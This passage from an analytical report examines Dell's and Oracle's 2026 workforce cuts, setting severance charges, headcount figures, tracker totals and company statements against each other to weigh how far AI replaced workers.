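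The annual report also divides the charges by type of work, which gives a rough idea of who was losing their jobs.

| Severance charges | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, general and administrative | $522 million | $419 million | $297 million |
| Research and development | $40 million | $119 million | $130 million |
| Cost of revenue (such as production and customer support) | $86 million | $155 million | $142 million |

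In fiscal 2024, four-fifths of the money went to sales and administrative staff. Two years later their share was just over half, and the share for research and development had risen from 6% to 23%. Because these are shares of money, highly paid engineers count for more than they would in a headcount. Still, the cuts reached further into engineering than they had at the start.

### Dell's reasons

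Dell attributed the fall to employee reorganizations, limits on external hiring and "other actions to align our investments" with its priorities. It had given much the same reasons a year earlier. Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year* also cited the consolidation of facilities as a reason, which Dell did not name in the passage quoted here. When CRN asked for comment, Dell said only that it was always assessing its business to remain competitive.

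Dell did not mention AI when it explained the smaller workforce. The closest it came was to write that it had managed costs in coordination with its "ongoing business modernization initiatives". Elsewhere in the annual report, Dell described these initiatives as a way to use new technology, improve its processes and reduce costs, and it called AI the next wave of technological innovation. A reader could infer from these passages that AI helped Dell manage with fewer people, but Dell did not say so.

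At the end of March, Fortune (2026) covered both Dell's use of AI agents and its job losses in an article about the company's chief financial officer, David Kennedy. Kennedy said that Dell had spent two years modernizing and standardizing its systems, which now allowed it to use AI agents more widely within the company, including in its finance department. The article also mentioned the loss of 11,000 employees, but linked it to discipline on operating expenses. It is good evidence that Dell uses AI agents internally, but it gives little support to the idea that they replaced employees.

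Bob Venero, who runs a company that sells Dell products, told CRN that Dell's investment in AI was creating "more efficiencies, accuracy and better performance". He also cited changing market conditions, the sale of the software company VMware to Broadcom and the integration of EMC, a storage company that Dell bought in 2016. VMware was already a separate company before that sale, so the sale didn't directly reduce Dell's headcount. But Dell stopped reselling VMware's products in 2024 and may have needed fewer people as a result. Venero is an outsider with a commercial interest in praising Dell, so his view is weak evidence of why headcount fell.

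The steady pace of the decline is a reason to doubt that AI was the main cause. Dell's workforce shrank by about 10% in the year to February 2024, before companies used AI agents on any scale, and by about 10% in each of the next two years, while the technology improved greatly. That looks more like a company working toward a cost target. The growing share of severance in research and development fits the AI explanation better, since coding is among the tasks AI does best, but it would also fit a company that had already made the easier cuts in sales and administration.

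Falling demand is not a good explanation either. Dell's revenue grew by 19% in fiscal 2026, and its AI server revenue reached $22 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to TechRepublic's *Dell Q3 FY27 AI Server Revenue Hits $22B as Backlog Tops $132B* (2026).

### What Dell's entry does to the 2026 total

Without Dell's 11,000, the Layoffs.fyi total for September 2 would still be below the total for 2025, but that comparison is fair only if the 2025 total contains no similar entry. Dell disclosed its previous fall in headcount, of about 12,000, on March 25, 2025. If Lee counted that fall the same way, it is in the 2025 total and should be removed too. It is unclear whether he did, so the table shows both cases.

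| Treatment of Dell | 2025 | 2026 to September 2 | Which year is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 122,606 | 123,305 | 2026, by 699 |
| Removed; 2025 had no Dell entry | 122,606 | 112,305 | 2025, by 10,301 |
| Removed from both; 2025 had included 12,000 | 110,606 | 112,305 | 2026, by 1,699 |
| Latest fall moved to 2025, which had no Dell entry | 133,606 | 112,305 | 2025, by 21,301 |
| Both falls moved back a year; 2025 had included 12,000 | 121,606 | 112,305 | 2025, by 9,301 |

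Leaving out net headcount changes because they aren't layoffs makes the answer depend on the missing fact about 2025. Counting job losses in the year when most of them happened keeps 2025 ahead either way. But the second method is incomplete, because it removes Dell's earlier losses from 2026 without adding the losses that did take place that year.

### Layoffs since February 2026

In its quarterly report of June 9, Dell Technologies (2026) recorded $227 million in severance charges for the three months to May 1, up from $130 million a year earlier. The $227 million equals 40% of the charge for all of fiscal 2026. Dell attributed the expense to "workforce reduction activities". In March, People Matters had interpreted the lower annual charge as a hint that the restructuring might be stabilizing, but the new figure is evidence against that.

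Dell recorded $81 million of the $227 million, more than a third, under cost of revenue, up from $30 million a year before. Its profit margin figures show that nearly all of the $81 million was in its services business, which includes customer support and equipment installation. Dell did not explain the loss of those jobs.

The report led to claims that further cuts were coming. In *Dell SEC filing signals more workforce cuts as severance costs climb*, Chowdhury (2026) quoted a widely shared post on X about the $242 million that Dell had "already set aside for severance not yet paid". Chowdhury described this as additional to the $227 million, but the two sums overlap. Dell began the quarter owing $136 million, added the $227 million in new charges and subtracted $121 million, mostly payments, which left $242 million. Most of what Dell still owed was therefore for layoffs it had already booked.

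Some of those employees may still have been at work on May 1 and due to leave later, since Dell books the cost when a layoff becomes probable. Chowdhury noted that Dell announced no new layoffs in the filing and gave no details of new plans. Dell did tell investors to expect more reorganizations and limits on hiring during the rest of the fiscal year.

Dell does not appear to have published how many jobs it has cut since January 30, 2026. Dividing $227 million by the previous year's $51,700 would give about 4,400, but that estimate has all the faults of the original calculation.

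Layoffs.fyi seems not to have added Dell's spring 2026 layoffs, since its entry for Dell was about 11,000 in both April and September. The tracker's 2026 figure for Dell therefore consists mostly of people who left in 2025. Dell's current fiscal year ends on January 29, 2027, and it will probably report its next headcount that March. If Lee handles that figure as he did the last one, he will count the jobs Dell cut in 2026 toward 2027.

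## Oracle's numbers: leaks, estimates and the annual report

Oracle never announced how many people it was laying off in 2026. Until late June, the only figures came from employees, unnamed sources and an investment bank. Oracle then published its annual report, which showed a headcount 21,000 lower than a year earlier. Layoffs.fyi's entry for Oracle now matches that number.

| Date | What happened | Jobs reported | Where the number came from |
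|---|---|---|---|
| August and September 2025 | Layoffs in the US, India, Romania and elsewhere | more than 3,000 | Press reports |
| March 5, 2026 | Bloomberg reported planned cuts | "thousands" | Unnamed sources |
| March 31, 2026 | Layoff emails in several countries | 20,000 to 30,000 | An investment bank's earlier estimate |
| Late June 2026 | Annual report | 21,000 | Difference between two headcounts |
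| June 25, 2026 | Layoffs in Romania | 500 to 600 | Press reports |
| September 2026 | Layoffs in India | around 3,000 | Press reports |
| From September 14, 2026 | Layoffs in many divisions | more than 3,000, or 7,000 to 10,000 | Press reports; unconfirmed internal estimates |

Adding these figures together would count many people twice. The 21,000 figure already includes the 2025 layoffs and at least part of the round that began on March 31.

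### The 2025 layoffs

Oracle began cutting jobs early in the fiscal year. In August 2025 it gave notice to employees in California and Washington state, according to CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Employees With OCI, Media Services, Sovereign Cloud*. Several worked in Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the company's cloud computing business. More than 40 of those in California were directors, managers or vice presidents in software development. Their jobs formally ended in mid-October.

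More layoffs followed in September. ITPro's *Oracle layoffs loom despite strong financial results* reported a count of well over 400, taken from discussions on a layoffs website. Eurofound, the European Union agency for working conditions, lists more than 3,000 job cuts worldwide, including 404 in Romania, in *Oracle, Internal restructuring in World* (September 5, 2025). Eurofound compiles such entries from national media and company websites, and Oracle doesn't seem to have published a total, so the 3,000 is best treated as a press figure.

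State filings cover a small part of Oracle's layoffs. Halverson (2026) reported in the Seattle Times article *Oracle Laid Off 741 Seattle Employees in One Year. It’s Blaming AI* that the company laid off 741 people in the Seattle area between August 2025 and March 2026. Oracle's notice for the March round covered 491 jobs in Washington state, which leaves about 250 for the earlier rounds.

### The emails of March 31

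In early March, Ford (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* that Oracle was planning cuts across several divisions, including some to roles it expected to need less because of AI. The company had also frozen hiring in its cloud unit.

The emails went out on Tuesday, March 31, at about 6 a.m. local time. The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026) reported that employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received them from "Oracle Leadership", with no warning from managers or human resources. Oracle told them it had eliminated their roles in a broader organizational change and this was their last working day. It immediately cut off their access to company systems. On employee forums, people described losses of at least 30% in some units.

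Many US employees stopped working about two months before their jobs formally ended. Oracle (2026) told Missouri officials that it was notifying employees at its Kansas City campus between March 27 and March 31, and that they would leave their positions between May 26 and June 1. People Matters reported that employees were on paid leave for 60 days in between, which allowed Oracle to meet the federal notice requirement. Some employees objected that Oracle counted this period as part of their severance, because they had expected severance in addition to it. Employees had to sign termination paperwork to get the severance package, according to Fox Business' *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push*.

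Oracle declined to comment on reports that it was laying off thousands. *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports*, a Reuters story published by CTV News, attributed the claim to two people who had spoken to CNBC.

The official notices give exact but small numbers. *Oracle Lays Off 539 Kansas City Employees* (Pennic, 2026) reports 539 job cuts in Kansas City, in addition to the 491 in Washington. Oracle's campus there was once the headquarters of Cerner, a health records company that Oracle bought. *Oracle America* (US WARN layoff notices) lists another 702 jobs in four California counties and 62 in Westchester, New York. Together these notices cover about 1,800 people, all in the United States, so they can't be used to determine the size of the whole round.

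### How an estimate became the size of the layoff

The figure of 30,000 appeared in an analysis of possible job cuts weeks before Oracle's layoff emails. In January 2026, the investment bank TD Cowen estimated how much Oracle would save by cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs. Channel Dive, a trade publication, dates the estimate to February and describes it as the number of employees Oracle might part with.

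By March 11, coverage had begun to leave out the condition on the estimate. CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026) noted that several news outlets had reported a TD Cowen estimate of up to 30,000 job cuts. On March 31, The Next Web applied the estimate to the cuts taking place that day. It put 30,000 in its headline and wrote that TD Cowen had estimated the cuts would affect 20,000 to 30,000 people, or roughly 18% of the workforce. That percentage fits only the top of the range, since 20,000 would have been 12%. The article did mention that Oracle had not confirmed a total.

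The layoff trackers Layoffs.fyi and Skillsyncer then used the top of TD Cowen's range. TradingPlatforms' figure of 25,000 probably has the same origin, because it is the midpoint of that range. If so, all three trackers' figures come from one bank's scenario and are not independent evidence.

Another estimate from that week was at least based on direct observation. Newser's *Oracle Shares 'Difficult News' With Thousands of Employees* (2026) relayed an Oracle employee's comment to the BBC that up to 10,000 people might have lost their jobs, judging by the drop in active accounts on the company's internal Slack. This is still weak evidence, because it is one person's guess from a day when Oracle may not have finished closing accounts.

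### Where the workforce shrank

Oracle's annual reports for fiscal 2025 and 2026 show that its full-time workforce fell from about 162,000 to about 141,000 in the year to May 31, 2026. Both reports also break down the staff by type of work and location.

| Group | May 31, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | 7,000 (14%) |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | 6,000 (19%) |
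| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | 3,000 (8%) |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | 3,000 (10%) |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 (8%) |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 (33%) |
| **Total** | **162,000** | **141,000** | **21,000 (13%)** |
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | 9,000 (16%) |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | 12,000 (12%) |

Oracle appears to round to the nearest thousand, so its total headcount fell by about 20,000 to 22,000. The rounding matters much more for small groups such as the hardware staff, which could have shrunk by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 2,000. Oracle also renamed the cloud category between the two years and may have moved some people into or out of it.

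Research and sales together had half of Oracle's employees in May 2025 and account for 62% of the fall in headcount. Sales and marketing lost nearly one job in five, the largest share of any big group. CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security* (2026) also found many people in sales and related roles among those who lost their jobs in March, based on LinkedIn posts by departing employees.

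Oracle's research and development spending rose from $9.9 billion to $10.3 billion even though its research staff shrank by 14%, possibly because many of the 7,000 left late in the fiscal year and Oracle paid them for most of it.

The United States had 36% of Oracle's workforce at the start of the period and accounted for 43% of the net fall. Headcount in all other countries combined fell by 12,000. This makes the April press reports of around 12,000 job cuts in India alone harder to believe, because Oracle was also cutting jobs in Romania, Canada, Mexico and the Philippines. Oracle could have cut that many jobs in India only if hiring offset departures across the other countries outside the United States, or if many of the people cut there were still on the Indian payroll at the end of May.

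### Why there could have been more than 21,000 layoffs

Reporters often treated the fall in headcount as the number of layoffs. Halverson, for instance, wrote that Oracle had disclosed cutting 21,000 jobs and that 741 "of those layoffs" were in the Seattle area. As at Dell, the actual number of layoffs could be higher or lower, because hiring and attrition also change headcount. If Oracle hired 12,000 people during the year and 8,000 resigned or retired, for example, a fall of 21,000 would mean it laid off 25,000.

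Oracle does not publish hiring or attrition figures, but it did keep hiring. It reported filling 20% of its open positions above entry level with existing employees, which suggests that most of the others went to outsiders.

The annual report contains a crude indicator of departures. Many employees receive stock that becomes theirs over four years, and those who leave early generally lose the rest. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, Oracle canceled about 5% of the stock awards outstanding at the start of each year, and in fiscal 2026 it canceled 10%. If 5% is roughly the normal rate of departure, about 8,000 people would have left even without the big layoffs. The true rate could easily be different, because not everyone at Oracle gets stock, and those who do have a reason to stay.

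On that assumption, Oracle would have had to hire more than about 8,000 people to have laid off more than 21,000. It is very unlikely that the March round alone reached 30,000, because with the 3,000 layoffs in 2025, Oracle would have had to hire about 20,000 people in a year when it was shrinking and had frozen hiring in its cloud unit.

Layoffs could also exceed 21,000 because of when Oracle took its headcount. It did so on May 31, but most of the jobs in the California and Washington notices formally ended on June 1, and People Matters reported departures running through mid-June. If Oracle counted people until their formal termination, the 21,000 figure leaves out more than a thousand layoffs in those two states and perhaps several thousand worldwide.

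Oracle's annual report does not explain how it counted employees on paid leave. The fall of 9,000 in the United States suggests that Oracle had already excluded many of them from the count, since otherwise attrition and the 2025 layoffs would have to explain almost all of that fall. Even so, the date of the headcount makes the 30,000 figure somewhat less implausible than the arithmetic on hiring suggests.

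### The cost of the restructuring plan

Oracle also publishes its restructuring costs, which are mostly severance but include ended contracts and other exit costs. The company adopted a new restructuring plan during fiscal 2026 and expected it to cost up to $1.6 billion. On March 11, twenty days before the emails, it raised that to $2.1 billion. On September 11 it added $700 million, for a total of about $2.8 billion, and a new round of layoffs began the following Monday. These increases were a better warning of large rounds than anything else Oracle published.

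These totals are forecasts of the plan's full cost, which Oracle books in stages.

| Period | Restructuring expense booked |
|---|---|
| June to November 2025 | about $826 million |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | $156 million |
| March to May 2026 | about $800 million |
| June to August 2026 | about $300 million |

CRN took the figures up to February from Oracle's quarterly filing of March 11. The next row is the annual total minus those figures. The last row is an estimate based on *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reported that Oracle had booked around $2.1 billion by September.

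In fiscal 2026, Oracle booked $1.779 billion in restructuring expense, six times as much as the year before. The widely reported figure of $1.84 billion is slightly too high as a cost of the layoffs because it includes $59 million of other operating expenses.

Oracle had booked about $982 million, or 55% of the year's expense, by February 28, a month before the emails that drew nearly all the attention. Of that, $826 million dates from June through November 2025, when the press was reporting about 3,000 layoffs. That would average $275,000 per layoff, which is far too high.

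So Oracle either laid off many more people in 2025 than the press reported, or booked severance for people it had not yet told, or both. As with Dell, the expense can come well before anyone leaves. Some evidence supports such a delay at Oracle. A former employee told a Romanian newspaper that the company had decided on its June 2026 layoffs in Romania in the previous fiscal year and drawn up the names as early as spring, according to The Next Web's *Oracle cuts about 500 jobs in Romania as AI restructuring rolls on* (2026).

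If Oracle had been steadily booking the March round of layoffs in advance, its expense should have risen as March approached, but the expense for December through February was small. A larger, mostly unnoticed round in 2025 therefore seems the better explanation for much of the $826 million, although Oracle could also have booked a large batch of future severance when it adopted the plan.

If layoffs were proportional to the expense, about 45% of the year's 21,000 layoffs, or roughly 9,500, happened from March through May. That is close to the Slack estimate of 10,000 and far below 30,000. The match may be a coincidence, because severance costs much less in India than in the United States, and a round with many Indian employees could be considerably larger than this estimate.

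The same method gives a rough figure for the calendar year. Oracle booked 54% of its fiscal 2026 restructuring expense in the six months from December, which would put about 11,000 of the 21,000 job losses in that period. This estimate could easily be several thousand too low, for the reason just given. Amazon had 17,267 job cuts in 2026 by early September, so it might well rank first on a strict count of 2026 layoffs.

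The mix of jobs cut also changed during the year. CRN reported that the services business, which includes consulting, accounted for about 13% of the costs booked by February. The full-year figures imply that its share rose to more than a fifth in the March–May quarter. Meanwhile, the share booked outside Oracle's three operating businesses fell from about half to a little over a third. That category probably covers most research and administrative staff, so Oracle seems to have cut those jobs more heavily in 2025 than in the spring.

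Of the $1,804 million booked under the new plan, Oracle had paid $1,236 million in cash by the end of May and still owed $567 million. The plan's figure is slightly above the $1,779 million because Oracle reduced its estimates for older plans. The payments exceed everything booked by February, so Oracle had already paid employees at least some of the expense from March through May. The unpaid amount could cover several thousand people, including those whose jobs formally ended on June 1.

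### Layoffs since June 2026

On June 25, days after publishing the annual report, Oracle began another round of layoffs in Romania. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2026) lists roughly 526 layoffs at four Romanian companies in the group, and The Next Web reported about 500. Both figures are closer to the 500 that TradingPlatforms added at the time than to Dayanand's 600. Oracle's three main companies in Romania had 4,288 employees at the end of 2025, so the layoffs amounted to about one job in eight.

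Employees received two months of paid leave and severance of up to a year's salary, depending on their length of service. These terms were more generous than the notice period in the United States might suggest. The 21,000 includes none of these employees unless Oracle had removed them from its headcount before telling them.

Free Press Journal next put Oracle's September layoffs in India at around 3,000. Then, on Monday, September 14, Oracle began a wider round in much the same way as in March. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*, relayed a Business Insider report based on accounts from three affected employees and a copy of the layoff email. Oracle again cited "a broader organizational change".

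*Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026) draws on dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who said they had lost their jobs. They had worked in engineering, customer support and other functions, in divisions including Cerner, cloud infrastructure and NetSuite, which sells accounting software. Such posts are a fair guide to which teams Oracle cut, but a poor guide to how many people lost their jobs, because many employees never post. Oracle was still hiring for AI and data center roles, according to *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring, but hiring continues* (Hale, 2026).

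As in March, the last working day was not always the last day of employment. European Union law requires an employer planning a large layoff to consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities. The employer must then wait at least 30 days before the dismissals take effect, and member states can extend the wait to 60. In October 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that dismissals are invalid if the employer fails to notify the authorities. In the United States, employees entitled to 60 days' notice who were first told on September 14 would have stayed on the payroll until mid-November.

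Oracle gave no number for this round either. Press reports put the cuts at more than 3,000. That figure is better supported than the unconfirmed estimates of 7,000 to 10,000 from inside the company, but the evidence for it is not strong, and it may repeat the number reported for India. The internal estimates deserve no more weight than the Slack estimate did in March.

The plan's cost gives a rough check on the internal estimates. Oracle had used up almost all of the earlier $2.1 billion, and it described the extra $700 million as covering "additional actions that we expect to take". In fiscal 2026, the plan cost about $86,000 for each net job lost. At that rate, $700 million would pay for about 8,000 layoffs, which is within the range of the estimates. But some of that money may be for later cuts. A September round of only about 3,000 jobs would have cost around $260 million, leaving more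 than $400 million for other rounds. Oracle does not appear to have begun another round by early December.

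## What Oracle said about AI and its job cuts

Oracle told investors in writing that AI had reduced its workforce. Amazon and Dell did not attribute their cuts to AI when they announced or explained them, so Oracle is the best of the three companies for testing the claim that AI replaced workers. But Oracle never said how much AI had reduced its workforce, and its other statements in 2026 gave different reasons for the cuts.

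### The March results release

On March 10, three weeks before the layoff emails, Oracle (2026) published its results for the quarter that ended in February. It wrote that AI models had become so efficient at generating code that it had been reorganizing its product development teams into smaller groups. It said the technology let it build more software "in less time with fewer people".

This version of the replacement explanation describes something already under way. The timing fits Oracle's restructuring costs, which suggest that the company cut research jobs more heavily in 2025 than in spring 2026.

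Smaller teams do not have to mean a smaller workforce, though, because a company can form more of them. Oracle also wrote that it was building more applications for more industries, which could have kept the spare developers busy. But the phrase "with fewer people" suggests that it did not need all of them, and by the end of May it had 7,000 fewer research and development employees than a year earlier. Even if AI coding tools accounted for that entire drop, it would be only a third of the total fall of 21,000. Oracle did not explain the losses in sales, services or administration in the release.

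The statement was also partly a sales pitch. Oracle ended the same paragraph by claiming that AI code generation was making its applications "more competitive and more profitable". Oracle sells AI products and rents out computers to AI companies, so it benefits when investors believe that AI saves labor. Oracle gave no figures for the saving, and its employee-related expenses in research and development rose by $234 million over the fiscal year.

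Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, made a similar point to analysts that month. According to The Stack, a technology news site, he said that Oracle was "leaning very heavily into AI ourselves" and had a thousand AI agents "already live". The Stack cited this as an example of automation inside a company that was cutting staff. It is unclear from the quote whether the agents did Oracle's own work, and so could have replaced employees, or were part of the software it sells.

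Oracle did not disclose any change in headcount in its results or on its call with analysts, as Computer Weekly noted. In March, Oracle told investors that it needed fewer people to write software, but not how many it was about to lay off.

### The risk factor in the June annual report

Oracle's best-known statement is in its June 22 annual report. Oracle wrote that the adoption and deployment of AI across its operations "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". The sentence is in a risk factor headed with a warning that restructurings can be disruptive.

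A risk factor is a passage in which a company warns investors about something that could harm its business. US securities rules require most public companies to describe their material risks. The warnings also protect the company, because shareholders who lose money have a weaker legal case if it told them about the danger. Companies therefore have a reason to list too many risks, so a mention in Oracle's risk factors, which fill about 19 pages, is poor evidence that an effect is large.

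The statement in Oracle's annual report is better evidence that the effect exists, because a company that makes a materially false statement there can face action by the regulator and lawsuits from shareholders. US law gives forecasts such as "may continue to result" extra protection if they come with adequate warnings, but that protection doesn't cover statements about the past, such as "have resulted".

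Companies can also get into trouble by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Facebook over a warning about the misuse of user data. Oracle's lawyers therefore had more reason to use the past tense if AI had led to even a few job cuts than if it had led to none.

Oracle did not specify how many jobs AI had eliminated, which ones, in which countries or when. Some of the reductions may have been vacancies that Oracle left unfilled because AI covered the work, rather than layoffs.

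Oracle was clearer about how AI had this effect. It referred to AI that it had deployed "across our operations", which means AI that the company itself uses, not data centers it builds for customers. This supports the explanation that AI replaced workers, but doesn't show whether Oracle also cut jobs to free money for AI equipment.

Oracle first gave other reasons for adjusting its workforce: management changes, product changes, performance issues, changes in strategy, acquisitions and "other internal and external considerations". It then added AI, after the words "In addition".

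The same risk factor in Oracle's fiscal 2025 annual report shows which parts were new.

| Subject | Fiscal 2025 report | Fiscal 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | Oracle restructures "periodically" | Oracle has a plan in place and will continue to make adjustments |
| List of causes | Management changes, product changes, performance issues, strategy, acquisitions, other considerations | The same list |
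| AI as a cause | Not mentioned | AI has reduced the workforce and may continue to do so |
| Effect on productivity | "temporarily reduced productivity" | "reduced productivity" |

The list of other causes is standard wording that Oracle carried over from a year with far lower restructuring costs, so it does little to explain why the cuts were so much larger in fiscal 2026. Journalists had good reason to notice AI, because it is the only specific cause that Oracle added.

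However, some of the old causes of job cuts also applied that year. In September 2025 Oracle replaced its chief executive, Safra Catz, with Sicilia and Clayton Magouyrk, and put Mark Hura in charge of its sales organization. By May 2026, sales and marketing had lost 19% of its staff. A reorganization under new managers, rather than AI, could explain part of that loss.

Removing "temporarily" makes the warning stronger, though it may be only an edit. In the next risk factor, on hiring and keeping staff, Oracle added that AI tools may require new skills and that it might fail to retrain its current employees. Elsewhere it wrote that its investments in AI included "infrastructure and headcount". AI was therefore creating some jobs at Oracle and eliminating others, but Oracle published no figure for either.

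### Two other explanations in the same report

In the annual report's discussion of the year's results, Oracle gave a different main reason for its restructuring. It wrote that most of the initiatives under the 2026 plan served its emphasis on "developing, marketing, selling and delivering our cloud-based offerings", and it did not mention AI in that explanation. Some of the savings went into resources and locations better suited to the cloud business.

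Cloud services brought in 51% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, up from 43% a year earlier. With that shift, Oracle could need fewer people to sell and support software that customers run on their own computers.

Oracle was counting initiatives, and one might affect fifty people and another five thousand, so the count doesn't show that AI caused only a minority of the job losses. The two reasons also overlap, since a team that uses AI to run a cloud database with fewer employees fits both. Still, if AI had been the main reason for the plan, this would have been the obvious place for Oracle to say so.

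The discussion of results also weakly suggests a third possibility, that contractors may have taken over some of the departing employees' work. Oracle's services business spent $54 million less on employees and $37 million more on outside contractors. Both amounts are small compared with the $4.2 billion that the business spent in total.

Oracle mentioned AI again in Note 7 to its accounts, which covers restructuring costs. It said the 2026 plan was meant to carry out strategic measures and improve efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". In the same note, Oracle described the previous plan, from fiscal 2024, as a way to improve efficiency because of acquisitions and other operational activities, without mentioning AI.

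The two passages on AI differ in three ways. Oracle reported a result in the risk factor but described a purpose in Note 7. It wrote of AI "across our operations" in the risk factor and only in "certain functions" in Note 7. The risk factor also introduces the AI reductions with "In addition", which makes them look separate from the restructuring plan, whereas Note 7 makes AI part of the plan. If Note 7 is more accurate, some of the year's $1.8 billion in restructuring expense paid for cuts related to AI. The amount is unknown because Oracle divided that expense by line of business and not by cause.

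Ernst & Young audited Oracle's accounts, including the notes, but its opinion does not cover the risk factors or management's discussion of the results. Note 7 is therefore somewhat more authoritative than those sections, though mainly for its amounts. The auditors assessed whether the accounts present Oracle's finances fairly, not whether AI could do the work of the people who left.

It is also unclear when AI became part of the plan. The plan already existed when Oracle filed its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter ended August 31, 2025, and management later expanded it. Note 7 describes the original plan and the additions in one sentence. If AI became part of the plan only with the March 2026 expansion, it would explain few of the cuts Oracle had booked by then, which made up more than half of the year's expense.

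### What Oracle said afterwards

In the spring Oracle would not comment on the scale of the layoffs or on reports of further cuts, according to Verdict's *Oracle initiates job cuts amid increased AI spending*.

After the annual report came out, Oracle told the BBC that it would "continually balance our resources and restructure our development group" as its cloud and AI businesses grew (quoted in TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI*). Oracle was describing AI as something it sells, and gave the growth of that business as the reason for moving staff around. This doesn't contradict the risk factor, but Oracle did not repeat that AI had reduced its workforce. As in the March release, it singled out software development, although two-thirds of the net job losses were in other groups.

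Oracle's September 10 results release no longer included the claim about needing fewer people. Oracle (2026) wrote at length about AI products for its customers, including a hospital records system made up of AI agents, but wrote nothing about AI's effect on its own staff. It mentioned job cuts only in the list of risks at the end, which now included disruption from workforce restructurings, a risk that was not on the March list.

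Four days later Oracle began the next round of layoffs, again citing an organizational change in its emails to employees. The emails in both rounds left unclear whether AI had anything to do with the cuts.

### How the press reported the AI sentence

Oracle's annual report gives the headcount of 141,000 on page 10, and the sentence about AI is on page 22. Oracle did not connect the two. Journalists put them next to each other, and some then presented AI as the cause of the entire fall in headcount.

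Ingham (2026), in *Oracle sheds 21,000 jobs in a year as AI rewrites the payroll*, reported that Oracle had shed about 21,000 jobs, "blaming AI deployment across its operations". The Next Web (2026) said in its headline that the filing blamed AI, and called the filing "the most candid admission yet that AI is replacing jobs at scale". Oracle admitted that AI had reduced its workforce, but the words "at scale" were The Next Web's.

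CXM's *Oracle Cut 21,000 Jobs Last Year* claimed a little less. Its headline continued that Oracle's "Own Filing Says AI Is a Big Part of Why". That is still more than the filing supports, because Oracle didn't indicate whether AI's part was big or small. TechSpot's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI is reducing its workforce* is accurate in its second half, but many readers will apply that half to all 21,000 jobs.

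Other outlets kept the qualification:

- Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* described AI as "one of the reasons", although it treated the whole fall in headcount as layoffs.
- PYMNTS's *Oracle Reports AI Adoption Contributes to 21,000 Job Cuts* used a verb that leaves room for other causes.
- Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring* reported that Oracle had linked "part of the reduction" to AI, and listed the other causes.
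- Verdict attributed the reductions to multiple factors and put AI at the end of the list, as Oracle had.

Headlines often tied the cuts to AI more strongly than the articles did. Daily Sabah's careful sentence appeared under a headline that used the phrase "AI-led restructuring". HCAMag's *Oracle's workforce down 21,000 amid AI-driven restructuring* quoted Oracle's full list of other causes, which showed that the headline overstated AI's role.

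Accounts of Oracle's reasons for the layoffs were already muddled in the spring. In early March, Ford's Bloomberg report linked the planned layoffs both to the cost of data centers and to roles that Oracle expected to need less because of AI. A few days later, Fortune (2026) relayed that report as being about Oracle's shift from selling software licenses to running cloud infrastructure. Expecting that AI may soon do a job is a different reason for cutting it than AI already doing it, and by June Oracle was writing about cuts it had already made.

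At least one analyst firm erred in the other direction by understating AI's role. In the week of the March layoffs, Forrester's *What Oracle’s Layoffs Really Signal For B2B Marketing, Sales, And Revenue Operations* dismissed the "AI replaces jobs" story as too simple and lazy. Forrester argued that the economics had changed, that companies were cutting roles that no longer fit, and that Oracle "isn't cutting jobs because AI suddenly works". That last claim is hard to reconcile with Oracle's release three weeks earlier, and harder still with its annual report. Forrester may be right that economics mattered more, but Oracle's own statements rule out the idea that AI played no part.

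### The story of the 47 database administrators

Specific examples of replaced work would be better evidence than general statements. The most detailed example concerns a team of 47 database administrators in Austin, Texas, who kept databases running, tuned their performance and checked backups. AI tools reportedly took over most of this work, leaving three senior specialists to supervise.

In June, The Next Web repeated the story as Oracle's own account, but the restructuring passages in Oracle's annual report do not mention it. The earliest known account is a March 12 article by the financial news site investingLive (2026), which attributed the example to a single unnamed source.

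The article also cites unnamed insiders, who said Oracle had spent about eight months testing AI agents on database administration in its cloud business. They said internal figures showed the tools handled about 94% of database problems before a person had to step in. They also said some customer system setups had gone from six weeks to about six hours, and a 12-person team that did this work for large companies had learned that its jobs would be cut.

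All of this is plausible. Since 2018, Oracle has sold a database that automates much of its own tuning, patching and backup, so database administration is one of the first areas where the company could be expected to save labor. AI agents are also well suited to this kind of routine technical work.

But the article is unreliable where it can be checked. It described cuts of 20,000 to 30,000 jobs as "publicly confirmed", when the range was only an investment bank's estimate. It reported that the cuts could reach 45,000, more than twice the fall in headcount over the fiscal year. It also described severance of up to 18 months' pay for some employees, but The Stack later reported that an employee with ten years at Oracle got a week's pay for each year. Both reports may be true, since severance can vary widely between employees.

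Official records are unlikely to show whether Oracle laid off 44 of the 47 administrators. The federal notice law generally applies when at least 50 people at a site lose their jobs, so Oracle could have cut the 44 without filing a notice if it made few other cuts there around the same time. The article does not establish that Oracle laid them off. Oracle could have moved some of them to other work, and investingLive wrote only that the tools had largely taken over the team's responsibilities.

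If the story is entirely true and all 44 lost their jobs, they account for 0.2% of the 21,000 fall in headcount. The 12-person team brings the total to 56. Oracle would have needed well over a hundred similar cases to explain even a quarter of the fall, and no others as detailed appear to have become public.

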